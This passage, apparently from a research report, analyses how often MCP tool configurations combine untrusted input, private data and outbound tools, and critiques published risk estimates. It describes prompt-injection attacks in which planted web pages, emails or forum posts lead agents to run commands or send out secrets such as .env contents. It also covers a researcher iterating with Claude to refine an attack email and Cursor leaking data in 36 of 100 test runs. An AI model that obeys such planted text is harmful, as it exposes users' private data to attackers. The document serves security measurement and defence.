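Two of the MCPZoo shares are more than double their counterparts, and the third is less than half of its counterpart. The choice of catalogues can't explain much of these differences, because PulseMCP and MCP Market supplied 80% of the servers that Zhao and colleagues tested, and both are among MCPZoo's ten sources. In addition, 91% of the PulseMCP servers in MCPZoo also appear in MCP Store, its largest source.

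Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. MCPZoo classifies tools by whether the information they read is local or remote, while a tool counts as a private-data tool if the user would not want the information published. A tool that reads a Gmail inbox would naturally fall under remote retrieval in MCPZoo, together with tools that fetch public web pages, because the inbox is on Google's computers. In an attack, it is a private-data tool and may also be an ingestion tool. The 7.8% figure therefore misses private data held in online accounts, and the 47.2% figure includes tools that read such data as well as tools whose sources no outsider can change.

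MCPZoo also gives each tool only one category, since the seven shares add up to 100%, whereas Zhao and colleagues allowed a tool to have several roles. A shell tool can therefore count towards all three of their totals, but in MCPZoo it counts only as command execution and adds nothing to the three shares in the table.

Zhao and colleagues define outbound tools more strictly than MCPZoo does. They counted only tools that can send arbitrary text, whereas MCPZoo's category covers file uploads, e-mail, text messages and social-media posts. A tool that can upload only images, for example, would fit MCPZoo's category more easily than theirs.

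A few very large servers also affect the MCPZoo shares. One, mcp-allthetools, combines 1,061 projects and offers 8,816 tools, which is about 2.4% of the tools in MCPZoo and almost three-quarters as many as in the entire 1,360-server census. Another, for Amazon's cloud computing service, has 1,182 tools. More than 85% of the servers have fewer than ten tools, so a small number of servers count far more toward the tool shares than a typical server does.

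A server's listed purpose depends on who classifies it. MCPZoo classifies 53.7% of its servers as developer tools. The census by Zhao and colleagues puts 8.1% under development and testing, but it has separate categories for command execution, cloud services, data processing and AI utilities. Because the categories differ, these figures don't show that developer tools became six times as common in less than a year.

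These differences make it unsound to mix the columns, for example by taking the ingestion share from one study and the private-data share from the other. The smaller census's labels are better suited to identifying the three attack roles. MCPZoo gives a better idea of how much is available and of how many tools can change files or run commands, which the three roles were not designed to measure.

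### Copies and versions

Merging listings by repository address doesn't remove copied code, because a copy usually has its own address. MCPZoo therefore grouped forks (copies that GitHub links to the original project) with their originals, and did the same for projects whose documentation names another repository as the source. This reduced the 64,611 servers to 46,327. The other 28.3% were forks, copies or mirrors.

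The largest group was 537 copies, with identical code, of a template for building remote MCP servers on Cloudflare, a web-hosting company. Of these, 460 were on one catalogue, MCP World. Seven templates each had more than 50 copies within a single catalogue. Many of these copies may be developers' first experiments, published and then left alone, though the researchers did not investigate the reasons for the duplication.

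Removing duplicates can raise or lower a percentage. Suppose that 10,000 of the 64,611 servers can run shell commands, a share of 15.5%. If all the duplicates are among the other servers, removing them raises the share to 21.6% (10,000 of 46,327). If the 10,000 include only 1,000 distinct servers, the share falls to 2.2% (1,000 of 46,327). The overall duplication rate is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to know which servers were copied to correct a registry percentage.

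Copied templates can especially distort the measured share of servers with a rare property. The 537 copies of the Cloudflare template make up 0.8% of the 64,611 servers, more than five times the 0.15% share of servers with all three confirmed roles. A single popular template with all three roles could therefore multiply that 0.15% share without adding a new kind of server.

There is a good case for counting copies when measuring coding flaws, since a developer may patch the original while a hundred copies stay vulnerable, but when measuring capabilities, counting copies mostly records the same fact about the same code again. MCPZoo uses the 64,611 servers as its main set, so its capability shares still include copies. Zhao and colleagues removed repeated projects, but a copy published as a separate project could have stayed in their sample.

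Registries also create duplicates. The official MCP registry returns a separate record for every published version of a server, an average of 3.3 per server, according to the *mcp registry census*, a dataset that tracks the registry daily. If each record is counted as a server, 74.6% are duplicates, judging by their descriptions. Keeping only the latest version of each server reduces this to 3.6%.

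Tools can be double-counted too. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset that links servers to the projects that use them, keeps a separate record of a tool for each source, so the same tool can appear once because a directory advertises it and again because the researchers' software observed it on a running server. The separate records are useful for checking whether directories are accurate, but counting every record overstates the number of tools.

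Even with every duplicate removed, the list would count each server once, however many people use it. In MCPZoo, 78.3% of the servers have fewer than ten stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow, while 386 have at least 5,000. Weighting servers by stars would not correct for this, because stars apply to a whole project rather than to its MCP server alone. The most-starred entry, with more than 195,000, is n8n, a general automation product that people were using long before it had anything to do with MCP.

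## How the chance grows with each installed server

A registry survey gives the share of servers that can fill each role in an attack. To estimate the risk for someone with five or ten servers, a researcher also has to know how those shares combine. The best-known attempt is Pynt's 2025 study, which put the risk at 9% for one server and 92% for ten.

A simple formula derived from Pynt's published percentages reproduces its whole curve. This suggests that Pynt calculated the 92% from hypothetical configurations rather than observing it in real ones. A similar calculation, using the roles that Zhao and colleagues confirmed by running tools, gives 21% for ten servers.

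### What Pynt counted

Pynt labelled 72% of its 281 popular "MCP setups" as exposing a sensitive capability, 13% as accepting input from an untrusted source, and 9% as doing both.

The company put the risk at 36% for systems with two servers, 52% for three and 92% for ten. For five, its press release gives only "more than 70%", while the outside summary *MCP Poses Security Risks* gives a figure just above 71%.

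It isn't obvious what counts as one "setup". In its summary of the research, Pynt calls the 281 items "MCP configurations" and also refers to "MCP plugins". In the title of its webinar, *MCPs Exposed*, it calls them "281 AI agents". A configuration or an agent can include many servers, while a plugin is normally one server.

Pynt's numbers make sense only if each of the 281 setups is a single server. Pynt gives 9% both as the share of setups with both labels and as the risk for a system with one server. Those figures would have no reason to match if the setups were whole configurations of different sizes. Yosef also says the labelling was done "for each MCP", and the press release uses "MCPs" to mean MCP servers.

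However, one sentence in the press release says that 52% of systems composed of three servers "were found to be at high risk", which suggests that Pynt examined a group of such systems. The release doesn't say how many there were or who ran them, and a calculation from the single-server labels would also give 52%.

Pynt demonstrated attacks on some combinations. In one, an agent retrieved HTML supplied by an attacker and passed it to a shell plugin, which ran it. In another, a crafted e-mail reached a code interpreter through a plugin that reads mail. In a third, a Slack message caused an automation plugin to run terminal commands. These cases show that two servers can combine in the way Pynt describes, but they don't establish how often such combinations are exploitable.

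Pynt has a commercial interest in the subject. Its product page, *Chain-Aware MCP Security*, displays the 9%, 52% and 92% figures above a description of software for monitoring and blocking chains of MCP tools. The figures may still be right, but this interest is a good reason to check the arithmetic.

### A formula that fits the curve

*MCP Poses Security Risks* notes that Yosef did not disclose how he estimated the risk for several servers. Pynt says his full report, available through a form on its website, includes the complete dataset and an in-depth methodology. The reconstruction below is based on the published percentages, and the full report could confirm or refute it.

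Suppose every server belongs to exactly one of four groups:

- a share *s* has a sensitive capability only
- a share *u* accepts untrusted input only
- a share *b* does both
- a share *z* does neither

A user picks *n* servers independently at random. The configuration is high-risk if it contains both traits, whether in one server or split across two.

It is easier to calculate the chance that a trait is missing. A configuration has no sensitive capability if every server comes from *u* or *z*, and the chance of that is (u + z)ⁿ. It has no untrusted input if every server comes from *s* or *z*, which has a chance of (s + z)ⁿ. Adding these two chances counts some configurations twice, namely those in which every server comes from *z*, so zⁿ has to come off the sum once. The chance that both traits are present is whatever remains:

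P(n) = 1 − (u + z)ⁿ − (s + z)ⁿ + zⁿ

If Pynt's 72%, 13% and 9% are three separate groups, they add up to 94%, which leaves 6% of servers with neither trait. For two servers, the chance that neither has a sensitive capability is 0.19², or 3.6%, and the chance that neither takes untrusted input is 0.78², or 60.8%. Both figures include the chance that the two servers lack both traits, which is 0.06², or 0.4%. Subtracting the first two figures from 100% and adding back the 0.4% that was counted twice gives about 36%, which matches Pynt's figure.

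The other points match too:

| Servers | Pynt's figure | Formula, separate groups | Formula, overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 36% | 35.9% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 52% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 71% | 71.1% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 92% | 91.7% | 75.2% |

The formula has no adjustable parameters, so a match at all five points is strong evidence that Pynt used this method or one very close to it. For example, Pynt could have listed every possible pair and trio among its 281 servers and counted the high-risk ones. Both methods describe hypothetical systems, and with this many servers they give almost the same answers.

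The last column shows a problem with Pynt's wording. If 72% of servers expose "at least one" sensitive capability, that 72% should include the 9% that also accept untrusted input, and so should the 13%. The four groups would then be 63%, 4%, 9% and 24%, and the risk for ten servers would be 75%.

There are two likely explanations. Pynt may have sorted the servers into separate risk classes and described the classes loosely. In that case the curve is right for its data, but the true totals are 81% with a sensitive capability and 22% with untrusted input, both higher than the published 72% and 13%. Alternatively, the published totals may be right, and Pynt may have used overlapping shares in a formula meant for separate groups, which would make the curve too high at every point after the first.

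According to the press release, Pynt classified risk levels by "the presence and combination" of the two factors, which fits separate classes. But 72% of 13% is 9.4%, so if the classes overlap, the 9% is about what one would expect from two unrelated traits. That match could be a coincidence. The dataset should show which reading is correct, and the ten-server figure differs by about 17 points between them.

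### What the 92% means

If this reconstruction is right, 92% is the chance that ten servers drawn at random from Pynt's list include at least one with a sensitive capability and at least one that accepts untrusted input. The figure doesn't reflect how often real users have ten servers or which ones they choose.

The formula leaves out the attacker, the model's response to planted text and the host's confirmation settings, so it also doesn't give the chance of being attacked.

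Some accounts of the study miss this distinction. VentureBeat wrote that ten plugins create "a 92% probability of exploitation" and that even one plugin has a 9% "exploit probability". Pynt's summary encourages this reading by saying that ten plugins push "the exploitation risk to 92%". SC Media's *Why Model Context Protocols are the next AI security blind spot*, an opinion column written from Pynt's side, more carefully calls the figure a "theoretical exploitation risk". *MCP Poses Security Risks* is closest to the formula, giving a 92% chance of a vulnerable configuration.

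Exploits of MCP "remain rare for now", according to the notes to a podcast interview with Pynt's chief executive, The New Stack's *MCP Security Risks Multiply With Each New Agent Connection*. That is compatible with a 92% chance of having the tools an exploit needs, but would be very hard to reconcile with a 92% chance of being exploited.

SC Media's column makes a different mistake about pairs of servers. It says that two servers, one taking untrusted input and another with privileged execution rights, raise the likelihood of an exploit to 36%. But a user who has one of each already has both traits, so the formula gives 100%. The 36% applies to two servers about which nothing is known. Someone who can see their own configuration can check its tools instead of relying on the average.

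A high-risk combination of servers does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. In his demonstration, Yosef connected Claude Desktop to a Gmail server, which brought in untrusted text, and a shell server, which could run commands. This configuration was high-risk by Pynt's definition. But when he sent himself a malicious e-mail and asked Claude to read it, Claude warned him that it was probably phishing, and the attack failed.

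Yosef then asked Claude to suggest messages that might work. He tried each one in a new session and told the session that had written the message what happened, so that it could revise the message. Eventually one message got a new session to run code. The test proves that the pair was exploitable, but Yosef doesn't say how many attempts it took, and he could see why each one had failed. An outsider sending e-mail would normally get no such feedback.

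Pynt's claim that such attacks need no human approval depends on the application that runs the model. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 62.8% of the applications it examined required no approval before a tool ran, so the claim would often be true.

### Why the curve flattens

In Pynt's figures, the chance rises by smaller amounts as servers are added. The second server adds 27 percentage points, the third 16, and the fourth 11. By the tenth, an extra server adds a little over two points. These figures contradict VentureBeat, which also says the threat "compounds exponentially with each addition".

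This is because most randomly added servers soon become redundant. If 81% of servers have a sensitive capability, a user with three servers almost certainly has that capability already. After that, the risk depends only on whether any server accepts untrusted input. Each new server has a 22% chance of doing so, so the share of configurations still free of untrusted input shrinks by 22% with each server added. That share falls exponentially, so the risk levels off as it approaches 100%.

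The ten-server figure therefore depends almost entirely on the share of servers that get the untrusted-input label. With a 22% share, the figure is 92%. At 13% it would be 75%, and at 5% about 40%, even if every server had a sensitive capability. A reviewer who trusted messages from a company's own Slack workspace could get a noticeably lower curve from the same 281 servers.

Sampling error matters less, though it isn't negligible. If the 281 servers were a random sample of a much larger population, a measured share of 22% would have a 95% margin of error of about five points either way, and the ten-server result would range from roughly 85% to 96%. But Pynt chose popular servers from documentation and frameworks, and the margin of error doesn't account for the effect of that choice.

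### The same calculation with three roles

Pynt's two traits are enough for an attack in which planted text makes a model run a command, but data theft requires three roles. Zhao and colleagues counted how many of the 1,360 servers in their census had a confirmed tool for each set of roles.

| Confirmed roles on the server | Servers |
|---|---|
| Ingestion only | 121 |
| Private data only | 149 |
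| Outbound only | 89 |
| Ingestion and private data | 2 |
| Private data and outbound | 3 |
| Ingestion and outbound | 2 |
| All three | 2 |
| None | 992 |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows, which add up to 368, from 1,360.

With three roles, the calculation needs one more correction. It starts at 1 and subtracts the chance that each role is missing. A configuration missing two roles is then subtracted twice, so the next step adds back the chance that each pair of roles is missing. This step cancels the subtraction entirely for configurations missing all three roles, so the last step subtracts them once more. This method is called inclusion-exclusion.

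For ten servers, it works like this:

1. Of the 1,360 servers, 1,233 have no ingestion tool, so the chance that ten random servers all lack one is (1,233/1,360)¹⁰, or 37.5%. The chance of having no private-data tool is (1,204/1,360)¹⁰, or 29.6%. For outbound tools it is (1,264/1,360)¹⁰, or 48.1%. These add up to 115.2%, which is more than 100% because they overlap.
2. The chance of having neither an ingestion tool nor a private-data tool is (1,081/1,360)¹⁰, or 10.1%. For ingestion and outbound it is (1,141/1,360)¹⁰, or 17.3%, and for private data and outbound it is (1,113/1,360)¹⁰, or 13.5%. These add up to 40.9%.
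3. The chance that none of the ten servers has any role is (992/1,360)¹⁰, or 4.3%.
4. The chance that all three roles are present is 100% − 115.2% + 40.9% − 4.3%, or about 21%.

The same steps give these results for smaller configurations:

| Servers | All three confirmed roles present |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 21% |

Zhao and colleagues did not make this calculation. It applies their counts to an imaginary user who picks servers at random from the census.

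Ten picks have only about a 1.5% chance of including at least one of the two servers that have every role, so nearly all of the 21% comes from roles on separate servers.

This curve also has a different shape from Pynt's. Because each role is rare, one or two servers can rarely supply all three, and each server added makes the next more likely to supply whatever is still missing. The increases grow until about the twelfth server, which adds a little over four percentage points, and then shrink. At twenty servers the chance is about 60%. So the risk can accelerate at first, but only when the necessary roles are uncommon.

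### Why one model gives 92% and the other 21%

The obvious difference is that one model requires two traits and the other requires three. That accounts for part of the gap. It is possible to move from one result to the other by changing one input at a time, always with ten servers:

- Pynt's shares, treated as separate groups, give 92%.
- Lowering the share of servers that bring in untrusted text from Pynt's 22% to the census's 9.3% gives 62%.
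- Replacing Pynt's 81% for sensitive capabilities with the census's 11.5% for private data gives 43%.
- Requiring an outbound tool as well gives 21%.

The size of each step depends on the order of the steps, but the two changes in the input rates clearly have a large effect. Pynt's definition of a sensitive capability is also much broader than access to private data, because it includes actions such as running code.

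The standard of evidence affects the estimated chance even more than the number of roles does. In the named categories of the census, only 21% to 30% of the servers labelled for a given role kept it after testing. Those rates imply that descriptions had placed roughly 44% of servers in the ingestion role, 39% in the private-data role and 27% in the outbound role. With these shares, the three-role model gives ten servers about a 95% chance of covering all three roles, which is higher than Pynt's figure.

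The figure for the same 1,360 servers is therefore 95% or 21%, depending on whether a role counts when a description suggests it or only when a test confirms it. Pynt's labels are closer to the first approach.

The 21% result for ten servers is probably too low, because the researchers couldn't open the accounts that some servers needed. The same rough correction that raised the census's 27.2% to about 39% raises the ten-server result to about 40%, and the three-server result from 1.1% to 2.3%.

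Estimates also differ on how often one server fills several roles. According to Help Net Security, Noma Security found that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. In the census, only 2 of the 96 servers with a confirmed outbound tool (about 2%) also filled both of the other roles. Both results can be accurate because Noma sampled popular servers and used broader categories.

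If half of those 96 servers had all three roles, with the total for each role unchanged, the risk from a single server would rise more than twentyfold, from 0.15% to 3.5%. The risk from ten servers would less than double, from 21% to 36%. Overlap within a server matters most in small configurations, because in larger ones other servers can supply the missing roles.

### When users don't choose at random

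Both models assume that users choose each server independently of the others, but people choose servers to suit their work. Someone who wants an assistant to research a topic, save notes and e-mail the results needs servers with different abilities. A developer may instead install several servers that all work on code.

Suppose 100 users have two servers each, and the groups behind Pynt's shares don't overlap. Of the 200 installed servers, 144 have only a sensitive capability, 26 only accept untrusted input, 18 do both, and 12 do neither.

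If the users choose at random, about 36 of them end up with a configuration that has both traits. If they instead choose complementary servers, each of the 26 servers that only accept untrusted input goes to a different user, who pairs it with a server that has only a sensitive capability. Each of the 18 servers with both traits goes to another user. This gives 26 + 18, or 44, high-risk configurations.

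Finally, suppose users choose similar servers. Thirteen users each install two of the 26 servers that take untrusted input but have no sensitive capability. Nine users each install two of the 18 servers that have both. The remaining users have no server that takes untrusted input, so only nine configurations are high-risk.

The same reasoning applies to ten servers per user:

| How users choose | Two servers each | Ten servers each |
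|---|---|---|
| Similar servers | 9 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| At random | 36 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Complementary servers | 44 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Every row uses the same mix of installed servers. The arrangements are extremes, and real users surely fall somewhere between them, but Pynt's figures of 72%, 13% and 9% aren't enough to determine where. For ten servers, the published rates are compatible with any chance from 9% to 100%.

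When three roles are all rare, choosing servers at random produces a number of dangerous combinations near the bottom of the possible range. For 1,000 users with three servers each, using the confirmed roles from the census, random choice gives about 11 dangerous combinations. If users deliberately chose one server for each role wherever they could, there would be about 211, limited only by the number of outbound servers. If they kept to similar servers, there would be about two. In this example, assuming independence could overstate the risk several times over or understate it nearly twentyfold.

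A random draw also doesn't account for popularity, because it gives every server in the census the same chance of selection. Among the servers in Zhao and colleagues' test chains, `fetch` had 23.4 million downloads, while `instantly`, which can create e-mail campaigns, had 1,800. Downloads don't equal users, since automated systems also download packages, but the two servers are clearly not equally likely to be on someone's computer.

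A user who has fetch and filesystem has two of the three roles and lacks only an outbound tool. Adding one random server from the census gives a 7% chance of covering all three roles, compared with 1.1% for three random servers. Adding eight gives a 44% chance, compared with 21% for ten random servers. These figures treat fetch as an ingestion tool only. If it also counts as an outbound tool, fetch and filesystem alone cover all three roles.

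A host with a built-in tool that reads private files also raises the chance, because the installed servers then need to supply only ingestion and outbound tools. The chance rises from 1.1% to 4.2% for three random servers and from 21% to 32% for ten.

Adding a server never makes a dangerous combination less likely, whichever servers people choose, because it can't remove a role that is already present. How quickly the chance rises depends on which servers people install together, and registry percentages don't show this.

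## What people actually install together

No academic study appears to have collected real users' configurations and reported what share contain a dangerous combination. That share would be the most direct measure of how common such combinations are, and neither the registry surveys nor the risk curves provide it. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from star and download counts, configuration files that developers have saved in public repositories, and what hosts can do before anyone installs a server.

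### A few servers get most of the attention

A registry lists each server once, no matter how many people run it. Suppose ten of a registry's 1,000 servers, or 1%, can send e-mail. The share of users who have a tool that can send e-mail could be zero if nobody has installed any of the ten, or at least 50% if one of them is in half of all configurations.

Real use is probably closer to the lopsided case. An analysis from the technology publisher O'Reilly (2025) compared the GitHub stars of 2,874 servers listed on PulseMCP. The ten most-starred servers had 45.7% of all the stars, and the top 10% had 88.3%. Browser Use, which lets a model operate a web browser, had about 61,000 stars.

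Stars are a weak measure of use, though, because people can star a project without running it. O'Reilly warns that stars don't measure downloads or even necessarily popularity. The analysis also excluded some repositories, including those that contain several servers. That would leave out fetch and filesystem, which share a repository with the other reference servers, even though fetch has millions of downloads.

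Many other projects have almost no following. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 131,727 MCP-related repositories on GitHub that contained code and had been active since the start of 2025. Only 33,319 (25%) had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes to the code). These repositories include applications as well as servers, and a project without stars can still have users, such as employees of the company that wrote it.

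Anthropic's count of active servers also suggests that many listed servers see little use. The company reported 10,000 active servers within the protocol's first year, according to Chidambaram and colleagues, while Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from registries in mid-2025. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a server, so the comparison is only rough.

Three categories received 72.6% of the stars in the O'Reilly analysis: software engineering, computer and web automation, and databases and search. A developer who wants an assistant to look up an error, check a database and correct the code has a reason to install a server from each. The web server could supply the ingestion tool and the database server the private-data tool. But star counts don't show whether the same people use all three kinds of server.

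### Weighting by downloads

Downloads are closer to use than stars are. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers on GitHub and the Smithery registry. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, could match 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from npm and PyPI. Weighting by downloads changes the picture considerably:

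| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads or retrieves data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Changes something outside the model | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Works in an open-ended environment, such as any website | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Belongs to a company's official server | 4.8% | 58% |

The third row matters most for data theft. One popular example is Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a web browser. It can fill two of the three roles, because a browser can bring in an outsider's text by opening a page and send text out by filling in a form. Weighting by popularity would therefore probably raise the 21% estimate for ten servers, which came from random draws.

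Stein's categories are too broad to show by how much. Tools that read data include both public web search and private databases, which fill different roles in an attack. Tools that change something include ones that send e-mail and ones that only edit a local file. When dividing downloads between reading and acting, Stein also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a download of a server with thirty tools counts thirty times as much as a download of a server with one.

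The weights also go out of date quickly. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because of tools that control browsers and computers. A risk curve weighted by 2024 downloads would have missed most of that shift.

The download counts include automated downloads but leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in Claude's web application. Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Use counts from Smithery, which include remote servers, suggest that the download counts tilt moderately towards developers, since IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery.

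The main difficulty in measuring combinations is that npm and PyPI count each package's downloads separately. If fetch and filesystem each have a million downloads, one million people could have installed both, which would give each person two of the three roles, or two million people could have installed one each.

### Configuration files in public repositories

A configuration file records which servers a developer has installed together. Some developers save theirs in a public repository alongside their code, so that everyone on the project can use the same servers. *MCP-Eco* collected these files in a dataset frozen on 23 June 2026.

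Their software first found 16,165 repositories that appeared to use MCP. It then requested twelve standard file paths from each, such as .mcp.json and .cursor/mcp.json, and extracted 9,200 declarations, each of which is one server's entry in one file. It matched 5,975 declarations (65%) to a known server by package name, web address or server name. Some repositories declare the same server in more than one file, so these matches represent 5,138 distinct repository-server pairs.

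*MCP-Eco* names the question of which servers people declare together as a subject for future research. It gives no share of dangerous combinations, but a researcher could estimate one from the published data:

1. Take every file that declares at least one server, and identify the servers.
2. Label each server's tools with the three roles.
3. Count the files in which all three roles are present.
4. Shuffle the servers among the files many times, keeping the size of each file and the popularity of each server the same, and repeat the count.

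The last step would test the assumption behind the risk curves. People would be choosing complementary servers if the real files contained more dangerous combinations than the shuffled ones, and similar servers if they contained fewer.

Combinations have to be counted per file because different hosts read different files. If Cursor's file declares fetch and filesystem, and another host's file declares Gmail, a count per repository would report all three example servers as a combination, even though no single host may ever load them all.

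Failed matches would hide many combinations. If each declaration had an independent 65% chance of a match, the dataset would identify all three servers in a trio only 27% of the time (0.65³). Wrong matches could create false combinations, and *MCP-Eco* acknowledges that one of its rules can link a declaration to the wrong server. Nobody has yet measured how accurate the matches are.

The tool lists are also incomplete, because the project's software could query only servers that it could start or reach without credentials or local set-up. For a mail server that needs a login, a researcher would usually have to rely on a directory's description of the tools.

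Even perfect matching would cover only public repositories, not personal or company machines. A developer might save a project's database server in the repository but keep Gmail in a private configuration. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* found that 8.8% of host applications keep server lists in both a file and a database. These hosts typically use the file for a project's servers and the database for servers that the user manages or the application discovers. A public file from such a host would show only part of the user's configuration.

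The twelve paths also miss some hosts. In the same study, 14.8% of applications stored their server lists only in a database. Among those that used files, the most common filename, mcp.json, appeared in 30.7%. These are shares of applications, not of users, so the share of users missed may be smaller if most people use a few well-known hosts.

Other problems would inflate the estimate. People may declare a server without ever running it, and *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* found that 77.2% of applications let users switch servers or tools on and off. Some committed files may only be examples for readers of a project's documentation. Such examples are likely in repositories that publish their own servers, which the dataset keeps.

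Security companies whose software runs on customers' machines can more easily see complete configurations, including private ones. A percentage from such a company is useful only if the company reports how many machines and organisations it covered, how it selected them, and whether users agreed to the collection. Customers who buy software to inspect MCP servers probably run more of them than most people.

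### Passwords and keys in the same files

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. A secret here means anything that grants access, such as a password, an API key or a database address containing a password. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. More may have worked, because the company cannot automatically check many kinds of secret.

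The most common types among the working secrets were:

| Secret | Share of working secrets |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 19.2% |
| PostgreSQL database connection | 14.0% |
| Firecrawl API key | 11.9% |
| Perplexity API key | 11.2% |
| Brave Search API key | 11.0% |

Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search all retrieve material from the web, so about 34% of the working secrets belong to services that could supply an ingestion tool. A PostgreSQL connection opens a database, which may hold private data. Both kinds of server are evidently common among people who publish their keys. But GitGuardian reports secrets by type, so its figures don't show how often a web-search key and a database password were in the same file. Someone with access to the underlying scans could probably count this.

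The total of 24,008 secrets also can't be converted into a rate, because GitGuardian doesn't define "MCP-related" or report how many files it searched. It partly blames official set-up guides, which show users how to put an API key or database password directly in the configuration. Anyone who follows those instructions and then publishes the file exposes the secret.

Anyone can copy a secret from a public file without tricking a model. For dangerous combinations, the finding is more relevant to private files, since people follow the same set-up guides for those.

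### How many servers a user has

Pynt's risk curve covers one to ten servers, but there is no reliable figure for how many a typical user has. Download counts can't provide one because they don't identify users. Dividing the 9,200 declarations in *MCP-Eco* by its 16,165 repositories doesn't work either, because some of those repositories only contain code for connecting to servers. The dataset could give the number of servers per public file, subject to the limits already described.

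Even the average number of servers per user wouldn't be enough to estimate how many users have a high-risk configuration. Suppose 100 users average three servers each, but 70 have one, ten have three and 20 have ten. On Pynt's curve, about 30 of them have a high-risk configuration, compared with 52 if everyone had exactly three. The 92% figure applies only to the 20 users with ten servers.

Unequal numbers of servers raise the total on the curve based on the three roles that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. That curve gives four or five dangerous combinations among the 100 users, compared with about one if everyone had three servers. Almost all of them belong to the 20 users with ten servers. The total goes up because this curve gets steeper over this range of server counts, whereas Pynt's rises fastest at the start, so unequal numbers lower its total.

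If the three-role curve is more accurate, a survey of typical users could miss most of the problem. The survey would need to include enough people with many servers to measure their risk separately, and to count only the servers they have switched on at the same time.

### A coding assistant with no servers

Built-in tools can make the number of servers almost irrelevant. Take a coding assistant with an empty configuration:

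```json
{
  "mcpServers": {}
}
```

Suppose the host itself can read files, fetch web pages and run shell commands. The host is hypothetical, but the built-in file and command tools mentioned earlier are real, and Stein describes Claude Code asking users to review requests to fetch data from websites.

An attack could take this path:

1. The user asks the assistant to fix an error with the help of a public forum post. The web tool brings in the post, which contains an attacker's instructions.
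2. The model follows the instructions and opens .env, a file in which developers often keep passwords and keys.
3. The model runs a shell command that sends the file's contents to the attacker's address.

All three roles are present, but a survey of installed servers would record none of them. Removing the shell might not be enough, because the web tool may also be able to send data out. Limiting both tools to approved sites would keep them from leaking data, unless an outsider could read what one of those sites received.

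Reading files counts as private-data access only if the files are private, but on developers' machines they often are. GitGuardian examined data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware stole from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. However, 59% of the machines were automated build systems, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop.

The census by Zhao and colleagues gives a sense of how much built-in tools change the risk curve. The table applies the same random-choice calculation as before to their confirmed roles, and shows the chance that all three roles are present:

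| Built-in tools | No servers | One | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 21% |
| Private-file reading | 0% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 11% | 32% |
| Private-file reading, and web access that can't send data out | 0% | 7.1% | 20% | 31% | 52% |
| Private-file reading, and a shell with internet access | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row lacks only an outbound tool. Of the 1,360 servers in the census, 1,264 don't have one, so the chance that at least one of *n* servers supplies it is 1 − (1,264/1,360)ⁿ. With a single server, that chance is about 48 times as high as for a host with no built-in tools.

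The last row may describe many MCP users. Software development and other IT servers account for 90% of the downloads Stein counted, and Stein's example of a typical download is someone adding a server to a coding agent. If most of those agents have a shell with internet access, most of their users have a dangerous combination before they install any MCP servers. This considers only the tools' capabilities, and the host may still ask for approval or confine the shell to a sandbox.

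For those users, servers still matter because they widen what an attack can reach. Adding Gmail to the coding assistant exposes a mailbox as well as the files on the machine, and gives an attacker another place to plant instructions.

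## From a dangerous combination to a working attack

A configuration with all three roles leaks data only when a model reads planted text and acts on it. To find out how often that happens, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools, using popular servers from their census, and attacked each chain ten times. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs leaked data.

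### Ten chains, ten runs each

The researchers picked ten tools for each role, favouring servers with many GitHub stars and downloads while keeping some variety. The ingestion tools included fetch, several web scrapers and two mail readers. The private-data tools included ones that read files, print the computer's environment variables, open Excel workbooks and read a Slack channel's history. The outbound tools could, for example, send mail, post to Slack, edit Notion pages or create documents in Feishu, an office suite. The researchers made nine chains by randomly combining tools from different servers, and a tenth from three tools on the Microsoft 365 server.

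For each chain, the researchers planted text directing the model to use the private-data tool and then the outbound tool. They added the chain's servers to Cursor, let it run tools automatically, and made a routine request, such as asking for the contents of a web page. A run succeeded only if the private data reached the receiver they had chosen. This test was stricter than the census's test for outbound tools, which required only a call containing a secret.

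All 100 runs used Auto, Cursor's default setting, which lets Cursor choose the model. Three chains leaked in six to eight of their ten runs, so they account for at least half of the 36 successes. The other six chains that worked succeeded in two to three of their ten runs on average.

The set-up helped the attacker, because the researchers knew which tools were installed and the simulated user was certain to open the planted content. But the researchers didn't tune the text or reword it after a failure, as a real attacker might.

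### Why nine chains but only 36 runs

If a single run of a chain leaks data with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak in ten runs is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Under this rule, a chain that leaks in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of counting as successful. The chance is 89% for a chain that leaks in 20% of runs and 99% for one that leaks in 36%. A score of nine out of ten is therefore quite possible even if most chains usually fail. If the researchers had run each chain once, the expected score would have been between three and four.

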